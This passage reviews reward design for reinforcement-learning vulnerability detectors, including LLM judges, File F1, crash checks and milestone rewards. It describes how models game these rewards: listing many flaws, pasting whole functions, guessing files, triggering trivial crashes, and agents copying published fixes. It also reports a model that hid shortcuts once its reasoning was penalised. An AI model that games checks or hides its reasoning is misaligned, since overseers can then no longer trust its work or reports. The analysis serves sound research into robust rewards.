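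### Wrong explanations that a judge accepted

Li and colleagues compared three candidate judges on 400 answers by the untrained Qwen3-4B, and checked every grade by hand.

| Judge | Wrong grades, out of 400 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59 | 14.75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 1.25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.25% |

All the answers were about vulnerable code. *From SFT to RL* reports that all 59 of GPT-4.1 mini's errors were bad answers that it accepted. Most of these answers named the recorded type of flaw, or a similar one, but explained it incorrectly. For `make_buffer`, such an answer would report a null pointer dereference but blame the callers instead of the missing check on `malloc`.

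An error rate of 15% is high when right answers are so rare. Qwen3-4B finds the recorded flaw in 8.6% of vulnerable samples, or about 34 out of 400. If GPT-4.1 mini accepted those 34 as well as the 59 bad answers, 63% of the answers it accepted would be wrong, and a model trained with this judge would learn mostly from false explanations.

The real share may be even higher. In a separate analysis of 400 Qwen3-4B answers, Li and colleagues found that 138 called the code vulnerable and only 15 gave the right root cause. They don't specify whether these were the same 400 answers. If they were, GPT-4.1 mini accepted 59 of the 123 wrong explanations, and about four in five of the answers it accepted were wrong.

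An earlier check had missed the problem. Two of the researchers reviewed the judge's grades on 100 samples for the first version of VULPO, which used GPT-4.1 mini, and found them highly consistent with human judgement. With an error rate of 15%, they should have found about 15 mistakes. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the marking rules and samples differed, but they are a good reason to be wary of small checks.

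### Random and systematic errors

Random grading errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction. Suppose a right answer should earn +1 and a wrong one −1, and the judge reverses 10% of its grades at random. A right answer then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one −0.8. If the judge accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of right ones, the gap between the averages is:

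2(1 − a − b)

Right answers keep their advantage as long as *a* + *b* < 1. *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* (Plesner et al., 2026) studies noisy rewards.

Systematic errors are more dangerous because they favour a particular kind of wrong answer. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are right, 10% name the right type of flaw but the wrong cause, and 85% report no flaw. A judge that accepts every answer that names the right type is 90% accurate, yet it rewards two wrong answers for every right one. If training doubles the share of both kinds of accepted answer, the judge's accuracy falls to 80%, even though the judge hasn't changed.

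A judge's error rate therefore depends on which answers it grades. Reinforcement learning changes those answers, and it favours whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

### Listing many flaws

The marking rules can be gamed even if the judge follows them perfectly. When the code is vulnerable, the judge must ignore any extra flaws the answer reports, as long as the recorded one is among them. An answer about `make_buffer` that lists an integer overflow, a memory leak, a race condition and a null pointer dereference can earn the same reward as one that reports only the null pointer dereference, though a developer would much prefer the shorter answer.

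Patch pairs limit this strategy, because a model that gives the same list for the patched version reports the repaired flaw and loses points. But under VULPO's reward, this loss doesn't exactly cancel the gain from the vulnerable version, where a correct detection also earns points for location and explanation.

The next table compares three strategies for a model that cannot tell vulnerable code from its patched version. It assumes that a single guess matches the recorded type 20% of the time and that a list of five guesses includes it 60% of the time. A hit on vulnerable code earns 0.7, which is 0.4 for the verdict plus half marks for location (0.1) and explanation (0.2). A miss or a false alarm earns −0.4, and not reporting the repaired flaw in patched code earns 0.4.

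| Strategy | Vulnerable code | Patched code | Average | Average with vulnerable code weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "safe" | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Name one likely type | −0.18 | +0.24 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| List five likely types | +0.26 | −0.08 | +0.09 | +0.22 |

The long list gets the highest reward, even though the model has learned nothing about the patch. VULPO gives vulnerable samples extra weight to stop the model from calling everything safe, but this also increases the reward for the long list.

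The published results suggest that guessing of this kind explains only part of VULPO-4B's score. Correcting for it as for DREA, by subtracting the pairs that a model gets completely wrong, lowers VULPO-4B's score from 22.6 to 16.4 points. The supervised model's corrected score is 12.0, so by this measure reinforcement learning added 4.4 points instead of 7.6. The correction may subtract too much, since a model can also get a pair completely wrong without guessing.

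Counting the flaws reported in each answer before and after training would be an easy way to check whether training makes the lists longer. In the one complete pair of answers that *VULPO* prints, the model reports one flaw in the vulnerable version and none in the patched version.

### Vague explanations and long quotations

OpenVul's root-cause reward has a different weakness, because it doesn't apply the same standard to the vulnerable and patched versions of the code. An explanation of the vulnerable version must align with the recorded root cause, but an answer on the patched version counts as a false alarm only if it reports exactly that root cause. The judge is instructed to accept reports of merely similar flaws in the patched version.

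A vague answer can earn credit under both rules. Suppose the model answers that `make_buffer` uses `len` without checking it, so a huge value can lead to an invalid memory access. On the vulnerable version, a lenient judge might accept this, since a huge length does make the allocation fail. On the patched version, the same judge might treat the answer as describing a different problem, because it doesn't mention the missing NULL check. The same answer would then earn credit both for finding the flaw and for recognising the repair.

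Li and colleagues also use these instructions to evaluate finished models, so such an answer would raise P-Pass@1 too. The more detailed reward is harder to exploit this way because it checks for the type of flaw on both halves.

The location score has a simpler weakness. An answer that quotes a huge block of code containing the right snippet gets half marks, so copying the entire function earns 0.1 whenever the verdict is right. On patched code, a model could quote every condition in the function separately and earn full marks if one of them is the new check, because the rules don't deduct anything for the others.

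GRPO can turn a reward difference of a tenth of a point into a large difference in advantage. Suppose all eight rollouts give the right verdict with equally good explanations, but four of them earn an extra 0.1 by also pasting in the whole function. Dividing by the standard deviation gives those four an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, the same as if the rest had given the wrong verdict. VULPO leaves out this division, so the advantages are +0.05 and −0.05 before it applies its other weights.

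A patch also doesn't always show where the flaw lies, as with CVE-2021-44758. A model can earn location points by learning which lines developers tend to change, such as calls with no check after them. But an answer that quotes the operation that fails can lose points if the patch didn't change it.

### How reliable is GPT-OSS-120B?

GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that both projects now use, made one mistake in 400. This is strong evidence that it grades the untrained model's answers well, but the test has several gaps.

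Many of the 400 grades were probably easy. When the model calls vulnerable code safe, the judge only has to notice that, and Qwen3-4B made this mistake in 262 of the 400 answers in the separate analysis. The test also covered only vulnerable code, so it didn't measure the judge's accuracy on patched code, where the grading rules are different. The judge made one error in 400 grades, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 1.4%. One pass through OpenVul's training data requires 124,752 grades, so the judge could make a few hundred errors or fewer, or as many as about 1,700.

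Most importantly, the answers came from Qwen3-4B before any security training, so they cannot include any habits the model later picked up because the judge rewarded them.

To address this, Li and colleagues had a second judge, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, grade the finished models. It had no part in their training.

| Model | Judge | P-Pass@1 | P-Pass@8 | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VULPO-4B | GPT-OSS-120B | 22.60% | 53.91% | 40.09% | 0.81 |
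| VULPO-4B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 22.32% | 54.01% | 39.04% | |
| OpenVul | GPT-OSS-120B | 21.08% | 47.01% | 38.25% | 0.85 |
| OpenVul | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 20.89% | 48.63% | 38.45% | |

The scores barely change with a second judge. If the models had learned to exploit a quirk of GPT-OSS-120B, the second judge should have scored them clearly lower. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that the gains are genuine.

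Cohen's kappa gives a less comfortable picture. It measures how often two judges agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*VULPO* doesn't say whether it calculated kappa on single answers or on pairs. If it used pairs, the judges would agree by chance on 65% of them (0.226² + 0.774²), because each judge accepts about 22.6%. A kappa of 0.81 would then mean that the judges disagreed on nearly 7% of the pairs, or roughly 520 of 7,880. If it used single answers, they would have disagreed on between 6% and 9%.

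The overall scores stay almost the same because the disagreements nearly cancel out. About 270 pairs would have passed only with GPT-OSS-120B and about 250 only with Qwen3.5.

When two judges disagree on whether an answer is right, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must add up to at least 6%, far above the 0.25% from the hand check. Either Qwen3.5 makes nearly all of the mistakes, or GPT-OSS-120B makes many more on the trained model's answers than it did on the original 400. Some of the disputed answers may also be borderline, with no clear grade. Only a human review of the disagreements could settle this, and the papers don't report one.

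The second judge also can't reveal weaknesses that both judges share. If both receive the same CVE record and patch, an error in that material can mislead both. Both will also accept a long list of flaws if they follow the rule to ignore extra ones. Two models trained on similar text may give high scores to the same fluent but wrong explanation.

The same limitation affects a newer experiment in *VULPO*, which first removed the explanation score from the reward, then the location score as well. The full reward had the highest P-Pass@1 throughout training, and the reward with neither score had the lowest. But GPT-OSS-120B is the default judge for both training and evaluation, so we can't fully tell whether the explanations got better or just suited the judge.

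### What happens when a model trains against a judge?

The best evidence on how LLM judges perform when models are trained against them comes from other tasks. *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, published in November 2026, tested whether it is possible to predict which weakness a model will exploit. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, using an LLM judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, including a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" and text made to look like a system message.

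They predicted that the first answer type to take over would be the one with the highest exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses of this type × share of those that the judge accepts

A weakness in the judge matters only if the model produces an answer that exploits it. The untrained model produced the 14 types of such answers only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added examples of these types to the supervised training data at different rates.

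A worthless answer type took over in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. That type had the highest exposure in all 12. It was also the type the judge was most likely to accept in only six of them, so testing the judge alone would have given the wrong prediction in the other six. In six further runs, the researchers added only two types, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the training data, and exposure predicted which type took over first in all six.

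A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its safety, as this comparison of a specialised judge with the model it was built from shows:

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Accepts a lone brace | Accepts "Thought process:" | Runs exploited, out of 3 on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 97.9% | 63% | 61% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 93.3% | 13% | 37% | 1 |

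Larger judges can also have odd gaps. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected nearly all of the worthless answers but accepted a lone brace on 85% of problems.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model initially solved about 17% of the time. Often few answers in a group are rewarded on these problems, so GRPO gives a large advantage to a worthless answer that the judge accepts. Finding vulnerabilities is about equally hard for the supervised Qwen3-4B, which identifies the recorded flaw in 17% of its answers on vulnerable code.

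The exposure formula gives a rough estimate of the risk for VULPO and OpenVul. In the main mathematics runs, no answer type took over with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step of 256. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 14.75% of Qwen3-4B's answers, which would be about 38 per 256. The hand check of GPT-OSS-120B found one error in 400, which would be 0.6 per 256, but the upper limit on its error rate is 1.4%, which would be 3.5. Because 1.92 lies between these two figures, the hand check is too small to rule out a takeover.

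This comparison is limited because a vulnerability judge's errors are probably spread over many kinds of wrong explanation, while exposure applies to one kind at a time. The threshold also comes from one small model and short mathematical answers. When the researchers added no worthless answers to the training data, no kind of worthless answer became dominant within 300 steps.

Other research studies reward hacking with rubrics, the checklists that a judge uses to score an answer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* describes CHERRL, a project that puts known biases into rubric judges and measures how soon a model finds each one and how fast the exploitation grows. Mahmoud and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records exploits after they have occurred. These exploits are closer than a lone brace to what could happen with VULPO's reward, because the answers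 can look reasonable while meeting the checklist in the wrong way.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that carry out tasks with simulated phone apps, such as updating contacts or booking a cab. Its verifier checks each action that changes something against a reference written by people. Ordinary code checks exact details such as identifiers, and a language model judges only flexible text such as the wording of a message. On 450 attempts, the verifier matched human labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for an LLM judge alone. Only 53% of the attempts that this judge accepted were correct.

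Even in this narrower role, the language model inside the verifier could be gamed, despite the verifier's high agreement on a fixed set of attempts. Code-like strings in an agent's actions could overwhelm the model, and Froger and colleagues include specific checks against hacking.

These studies are good evidence that training can turn a rare judging error into a common one. But none of them trained vulnerability detectors, so they can't show whether this happened to VULPO-4B or OpenVul.

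### A stronger test of the judge

A better test would use answers from the trained model, taken at several points during training. Security experts would grade them without seeing the judge's decision. The test should focus on answers that earned high rewards, answers on which two judges disagree, and answers about code samples that the model began to get right only during reinforcement learning. It should cover both the vulnerable and the patched version of the code in each patch pair.

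The test also needs enough wrong answers. If a judge rejects every one of 300 independent wrong explanations, its true acceptance rate for that kind of answer is probably below 1%. The 400 answers in the existing check may have included only about 120 wrong explanations of code that the model had called vulnerable.

Researchers could also write answers that target the known weaknesses, for example by listing ten flaws, quoting the whole function, or naming the right type of flaw but giving a false cause. Another simple test would be to grade each explanation against the record of a different vulnerability of the same type. A specific explanation should fail, while a vague one might pass against many records.

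Finally, the second judge should grade the supervised model as well as the finished one. Li and colleagues report the second judge's scores only for the finished models, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning would improve scores under an independent judge.

### Does grading the reasoning make it less candid?

Models such as Qwen3-4B write a long reasoning trace before their final answer. The trace can reveal a guess or a doubt that the answer leaves out, so it is useful for checking how the model reached its verdict. If a judge grades the trace as well as the answer, training may teach the model to write reasoning that the judge scores highly.

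Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes an accident of this kind. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied by mistake to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's reasoning.

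Whether the same risk applies to vulnerability detectors depends partly on what the judge receives. For OpenVul's root-cause reward, the judge receives the full analysis, "including its reasoning and answer", as it did in the first version of VULPO. The judge's instructions in the current version of VULPO have a space for the "candidate analysis", but *VULPO* doesn't state whether this includes the reasoning trace.

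GRPO changes the reasoning even if the judge receives only the answer, because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. But in that case the wording of the reasoning doesn't affect the reward if the answer is the same, so training puts less pressure on the model to hide anything there.

VULPO's reasoning about CVE-2023-1079, the keyboard driver flaw, contains useful information that could be lost. The model writes that a driver should cancel pending work when someone removes the device, and that no cancellation is visible in this function. A reader could take this as a hint to check the removal code. In its final answer, the model writes more firmly that no such mechanism is present. Its reasoning also calls use after free "the main concern" before giving any reason, so the model may have guessed the type of flaw first and then looked for an explanation.

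A judge that compares the trace with the CVE record could discourage two useful signals. A model that admits some code is missing might get a lower explanation score than one that makes a confident claim that happens to be right. On patched code, the judge might mistake a model's discussion of the repaired flaw for a report of it, even if the model goes on to rule the flaw out.

The comparison with Google's accident is inexact because Google penalized the written reasoning by mistake, while VULPO and OpenVul mostly reward accurate explanations, which could also make the reasoning more informative. Hiding the trace from the judge would also prevent it from detecting when a good final explanation contradicts the reasoning before it.

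A direct test would train two copies of the same model, giving the judge the full analysis from one and only the final answer from the other. Researchers could then compare how often statements that relevant code is missing appear in each model's traces, and whether they also appear in the final answers. Li and colleagues have released OpenVul's code, data and models, so other teams could run this experiment.

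## Can program checks replace the judge?

Ordinary code can grade some security answers without an LLM judge. One kind of check compares the files a model names with the files a patch changed. Another runs the software on an input the model supplies and looks for the recorded crash. Polished wording can't raise the score on either check. But neither evaluates the model's explanation, and a model can still earn rewards from both in ways that wouldn't help a developer.

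### Antares and its reward

The Antares models, which Vijay and colleagues at Cisco trained to search a repository for a given CWE category, have three tools:

- a read-only terminal for listing, searching and reading files
- a command that submits a ranked list of vulnerable files
- a command that declares the repository free of the vulnerability

A model can run 15 terminal commands before it must submit an answer. It has no network access, so it can't look up the advisory or the fix.

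The models start from IBM's Granite 4.0 models. After supervised training on security reasoning and example searches, they practise with GRPO on repositories that contain known vulnerabilities. The reward has five parts, all computed by ordinary code:

| Part of the reward | What it encourages |
|---|---|
| Localisation quality | Submitting the files that contain the recorded vulnerability |
| Submission behaviour | Ending with a list of files instead of submitting nothing or declaring the code clean too early |
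| Tool-use compliance | Calling the tools correctly |
| Exploration behaviour | Gathering evidence from the repository before answering |
| Malformed-output penalty | Avoiding invalid or invented file names |

Vijay and colleagues explain what each part is for but give no weights. Early in training, the parts for submission and tool use teach the model to finish the task. Once it does so reliably, localisation quality mostly determines which rollouts score higher.

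### How File F1 treats guesses

The test for Antares is VLoc Bench, which Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, built from public security advisories. Each of its 500 tasks has a repository from just before a security fix and the same repository just after it. The correct files are those that the fix changed, apart from tests, documentation and configuration. The score for the vulnerable version is F1 applied to files:

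File F1 = 2 × correct files submitted / (all files submitted + all correct files)

Suppose the fix changed three files, the median in VLoc Bench, and a model submits four files, two of them correct. Half of its files are correct (a precision of 0.50) and it found two of the three changed files (a recall of 0.67), so its File F1 is 0.57. A model that submits a single correct file scores 0.50. A model that submits nothing scores 0, the same as one that submits only wrong files.

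This rewards guessing. Adding another file raises the expected score whenever the file's chance of being correct is more than half the current expected score. If a model's expected score is 0.20, adding any file with more than a 10% chance of being correct will raise it, but a developer might not want to read ten files to find one flaw.

The results suggest that the smallest Antares model learned to guess more, but the largest did not:

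| Model | Training | File F1 | Precision | Recall | Files submitted per task | Tasks with no file submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | SFT | 0.108 | 0.149 | 0.101 | 1.30 | 5.8% |
| 350 million | GRPO | 0.135 | 0.136 | 0.178 | 4.23 | 1.4% |
| 1 billion | SFT | 0.188 | 0.263 | 0.179 | 1.55 | 3.0% |
| 1 billion | GRPO | 0.209 | 0.262 | 0.224 | 2.95 | 0.6% |
| 3 billion | SFT | 0.198 | 0.240 | 0.228 | 2.68 | 7.5% |
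| 3 billion | GRPO | 0.223 | 0.303 | 0.221 | 1.84 | 4.0% |

GRPO more than tripled the number of files the smallest model submitted, and the model's recall rose while its precision fell slightly. The 3-billion-parameter model submitted fewer files and became more precise, so its gain came from choosing files more accurately. It nearly matched GPT-5.5, which led the benchmark with a score of 0.229 at its highest reasoning setting.

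Even these leading scores are low. In 38.4% of the tasks, none of the 27 models named a single correct file. Average File F1 was 0.598 for repositories under 100 KB but only 0.058 for those over 10 MB. GPT-5.5 improved modestly when Vijay and colleagues doubled its search budget to 30 commands, but did much worse with 100.

### What happens after the fix

Every repository in Antares's GRPO training contains a known vulnerability, so declaring one clean is always wrong. Without patched repositories, training doesn't penalize false alarms, which gives the model an incentive to call safe code vulnerable. Qwen3-4B, trained under a category reward on data that included patched code, learned the opposite and called nearly everything safe.

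Priyanshu and colleagues tested Antares on the patched half of VLoc Bench, which Vijay and colleagues did not do. The table compares how often models submitted no file before and after the fix. The first percentage is calculated from the benchmark's breakdown of failures. A model that can tell the two versions apart should have a low percentage before the fix and a high one after it.

| Model | File F1 | No file submitted, vulnerable version | No file submitted, patched version |
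|---|---|---|---|
| Antares, 350 million | 0.135 | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Antares, 1 billion | 0.209 | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Antares, 3 billion | 0.223 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.221 to 0.229 | 15.8% | 19.2% to 27.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 29.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.091 | 70.2% | 75.0% |

The Antares models almost always report something, whether or not the recorded flaw is present. GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, has a lower File F1, but its output changes far more when the flaw is fixed. Qwen3.5-122B scores highest on patched code, but mainly because it rarely submits anything, whether or not the code is patched.

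Some reports on patched repositories may be correct because, as Priyanshu and colleagues point out, the fix removes only the recorded vulnerability and other real ones may remain. They also count it as a correct clearance when the model runs out of commands. They did not test the supervised Antares models, so it is unclear from their results whether GRPO caused the constant reporting or only reinforced it.

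Adding patched repositories to the training data, and rewarding the model for declaring them clean, would discourage false alarms. It would also bring back the problem of balancing vulnerable and patched repositories.

Patches can mislabel files just as they mislabel functions. In 14.8% of the tasks, the correct list has ten or more files. File F1 also gives full marks to a model that picks the right file for the wrong reason. *VulnGym* is stricter because it requires the model to identify the entry point and the critical operation.

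### When the reasoning disappears

A model can stop reasoning if its reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Another Cisco team saw this happen with Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model for security questions such as matching a CVE description to its CWE category. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe training it with GRPO, using a program that checked only the final answer. The model began to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning. In one example, the reasoning is the single word "No" for every prompt.

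The team added a format penalty. A program now checks that the answer has a marked reasoning section and that the section is neither very short nor repetitive. This prevents empty reasoning, but a long and false analysis can still pass.

Vijay and colleagues say that Antares needed no such penalty, because the model must write valid tool calls to see any of the repository. This requirement forces the model to search, but doesn't ensure that it reasons correctly about what it finds.

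### Running the program

Running the software gives more direct evidence than comparing file names. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 projects that Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests continuously. In the main task, an agent receives the vulnerable code and a short description of the flaw, and must supply an input that triggers it. The programs contain sanitizers, extra checks that stop a program and print a report when it, for example, writes outside a block of memory.

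CyberGym accepts an input if it causes a sanitizer crash in the version before the patch but not in the version after it. This rule separates the recorded flaw from most others, but it depends on the patch being complete. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches while examining inputs that still crashed the patched version. These patches could have made the rule reject an input that triggered the right flaw, so Wang and colleagues replaced the patched versions with later ones.

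Their corrections didn't catch every such case. *Mastermind* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) found three tasks among 200 in which CyberGym's own reference input crashed both versions. No answer that behaves like the reference can pass those tasks.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a different rule, which the company used to train two large general-purpose models with reinforcement learning. The program takes two facts from the sanitizer report for the reference input:

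1. The type of error, such as a buffer overflow on the heap.
2. The location of the crash, meaning the innermost function in the chain of calls that belongs to the project itself.

The check accepts a new input only if the crash matches the report in both type and location. Suppose the report for `make_buffer` records a write through a null pointer. The write happens inside `memset`, but that is a library function, so the check treats `make_buffer` as the location. A null pointer crash elsewhere in the project earns no reward. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of unrelated ways, so rewarding any crash would train the model to find the easiest one.

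Xiaomi rejected CyberGym's comparison because some patches are incomplete and unrelated changes between the two versions can alter the result. It also rejected an LLM judge because the judge's verdicts on the same input varied between runs. Such inconsistency is particularly harmful under standard GRPO because if eight rollouts all fail and the judge accepts one by chance, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65.

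Neither execution rule is always right. The table shows what follows from each rule in six situations.

| What the input does | CyberGym's rule | MiMo-V2.6's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the recorded crash, and the patch stops it | Accepts | Accepts |
| Causes an unrelated crash in both versions | Rejects | Rejects |
| Causes an unrelated crash that the newer version happens not to have | Accepts | Rejects |
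| Causes the recorded crash, but the patch is incomplete | Rejects | Accepts |
| Triggers the recorded flaw, but the crash appears in another function and the patch stops it | Accepts | Rejects |
| Triggers another flaw of the same type in the same function, which the patch doesn't fix | Rejects | Accepts |

Xiaomi reduces the problem in the fifth row by giving the agent the exact error type and function in the task description. The agent then knows which crash it has to produce, even if a different crash would demonstrate the same mistake. To find out which rule makes fewer errors, researchers would have to apply both to the same inputs and have experts examine the disagreements.

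### Partial credit in Mastermind

A model rewarded only for the exact crash has nothing to learn from when every attempt fails. Du and colleagues therefore reward intermediate progress on CyberGym tasks. Their system, Mastermind, trains one model to write a short investigation plan, and a second model, which they don't train, carries out the plan. The plan's reward depends mainly on the furthest milestone the second model reaches.

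| Milestone | Points | log(1 + points) |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful progress | 0 | 0 |
| Located the vulnerable code | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Created an input | 1.5 | 0.92 |
| Submitted the input | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| The test server accepted the file | 4.0 | 1.61 |
| The program ran but did not crash | 5.5 | 1.87 |
| The program crashed in the wrong way | 8.0 | 2.20 |
| The input reproduced the recorded vulnerability | 12.0 | 2.57 |

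Training uses the last column, with small adjustments for the plan's length and for failed runs. Before the logarithm is applied, the final step is worth 4 points, more than any other, as Du and colleagues emphasise. Afterwards it is worth 0.37, less than the 0.51 for going from locating the code to creating an input, so a wrong crash earns 86% of the maximum.

Standard GRPO can remove the remaining difference between a wrong crash and a reproduced vulnerability, as it can with half-right explanations. For example, two of eight plans might lead to a wrong crash while the other six lead to inputs that the server accepts without crashing. Ignoring the small adjustments, those two plans get the same advantage as if they had reproduced the vulnerability.

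The trained planner did not get stuck on wrong crashes. Du and colleagues tested it on 200 new tasks with each of three models carrying out the plans, and counted only full reproductions as successes. Successes rose from 352 out of 600 with the untrained planner to 431 with the trained one, while tasks that ended in a wrong crash fell from 62 to 35. With GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 72.5% to 84.5%, with up to eight attempts per task. The experiment doesn't show how much the milestones contributed, because the ablations remove the trained planner or the record of earlier attempts but keep the same reward.

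### What a crash check misses

Many vulnerabilities never cause a crash. CyberGym covers memory errors and similar faults that sanitizers can detect. The Python package in CVE-2021-43781 runs normally while it lets the wrong user publish a draft, and the login function in CVE-2026-25222 reveals which accounts exist, but only through its response time. A sanitizer would report nothing in either case. VLoc Bench can include such flaws because it needs only a patch. Its check therefore covers more kinds of vulnerability than CyberGym's, although it is easier to satisfy by guessing.

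A crash also doesn't show that the model understands the cause. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) had agents find a flaw, trigger it and repair it. A repair passed if it stopped the crash and the project's existing tests still succeeded. A small fraction of the passing patches only added a guard where the program crashed and left the underlying mistake in the code. The researchers suggest adding an LLM judge to assess patch quality, which would bring back the kind of grader that execution was supposed to replace.

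The checks used for training also don't measure whether a model can discover a flaw unaided, because CyberGym's descriptions usually give the flaw's approximate location and MiMo-V2.6's tasks specify the function. When Wang and colleagues withheld the description in 2025, GPT-4.1 reproduced the recorded flaw in only 3.5% of tasks, compared with about 9% when it had the description.

Newer models find far more flaws, but often not the recorded one. In CyberGym-E2E, agents receive the code and a working build, with no description of any vulnerability. GPT-5.4 found, triggered and repaired a flaw in 65.9% of 920 tasks. In only 22.2% of tasks did its repair also stop the recorded crash. Shi and colleagues count a task as a success whether or not the repair stops that crash, because a project can contain several vulnerabilities. A reward that required the repair to stop the recorded crash would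 treat about two-thirds of these successes as failures.

Discovery therefore needs a broader rule, such as accepting any crash that the agent can explain and repair. But the broader the rule, the more ways the agent can satisfy it with trivial crashes or shallow repairs.

### Testing the checker before training

Researchers can look for such weaknesses before a model can learn them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to reward programs. Its tool generates answers known to be wrong, gives them to both a flawed checker and a stricter one, and records which answers each accepts.

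| Task | Wrong answers accepted by the flawed checker | By the stricter checker |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 83.2% | 0% |
| Structured tool calls | 86.9% | 0% |
| Small programs | 55.7% | 0% |

The flawed checkers had ordinary mistakes. The arithmetic checker accepted the first matching number anywhere in the text. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut its false acceptances from 83% to 23%. The program checker accepted code that just printed the expected result. Removing that loophole cut false acceptances from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests eliminated them.

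Ray inserted these mistakes on purpose, so the percentages are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are in real checkers. The zeros apply only to the answers he generated. He also used simple search methods instead of training a language model, though in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials, a search needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that earned the reward.

A stricter checker can also reject good work. In a comparison of two real arithmetic checkers, both accepted all 40 correct answers. The looser one also accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers, while the stricter one accepted none. However, the stricter one could read only 76 of the 100 answers, and the looser one could read 90.

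A similar test for vulnerability rewards would need its own collection of bad answers. For Antares, the collection could include long lists of commonly patched files and the same list submitted before and after a fix. For a crash check, it could include known crashes in the wrong function and repairs that merely hide the symptom. The test should also include correct answers that differ from the reference, to measure how often the checker wrongly rejects them.

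Xiaomi tests the whole training environment in a similar way. In its software repair tasks, agents sometimes downloaded a newer version of a project and copied the published fix. A "hack agent" now looks for such shortcuts before training, including solutions left in cached files. Engineers close each one and run the agent again until it finds no more. They also inspect rollouts during training, because the model may find shortcuts the hack agent missed.

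Leaving a loophole open can have severe consequences. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO with a faulty checker raised the share of accepted answers from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. However, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong when GRPO began, so it had many wrong answers to reinforce. In the coding experiments in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, by contrast, models learned to exploit the reward very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. A loophole is most dangerous when the model already produces answers that use it, as with the worthless answers that LLM judges accepted.

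Another option is to use a cheap check on every answer and a better one on a random sample. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests this approach on arithmetic and coding tasks. If the cheap check gives an accepted answer a reward of *a*, a bad answer should earn *c*, and the better check examines a share *p* of accepted answers, then a bad answer that it catches receives:

a + (c − a) / p

With a = 1, c = 0 and p = 0.1, the reward for a bad answer that is caught is 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. The other nine out of ten bad answers escape the better check and earn 1, so the average is 0, as it would be if the better check examined everything. The correction is exact for GRPO only if the division by the standard deviation is removed. It also makes training noisier when *p* is small, because the correction then relies on a few large penalties.

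A project like Antares could apply this method by checking every list of files against the patch and having an expert or an LLM judge examine the reasoning behind a tenth of the successful lists. This would need far fewer judgements than VULPO, which has a judge grade every rollout, and would still penalise a model that found the right file for the wrong reason.

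## Do specialised detectors still matter beside general frontier models?

General models now find far more flaws in real software than small trained detectors. VulnLLM-R's agent found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities, while outside security firms have confirmed about 6,000 findings from Anthropic's Claude models. The larger models work as agents that search a project and run it, whereas VULPO-4B reads an extracted piece of code and answers once. Small detectors are useful mainly for code that can't leave a company's machines and for research into how rewards change a model.

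### How Mythos Preview searched for flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Because its skills could also help attackers, Anthropic first gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they ran it:

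1. The model rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5.
2. Many copies of the agent work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-rated. Each has the source code and the program in a container with no internet access.
3. The agent reads the code, forms a hypothesis and tests it by running the program. It then either reports that it found no bug or writes a report with steps to reproduce one.
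4. Another copy of the model reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and important.

The researchers' prompt did little more than ask the agent to find a vulnerability. They focused on memory errors, partly because a sanitizer can confirm them. Xiaomi used a similar crash check as a training reward, but these researchers used theirs to test the agent's findings.

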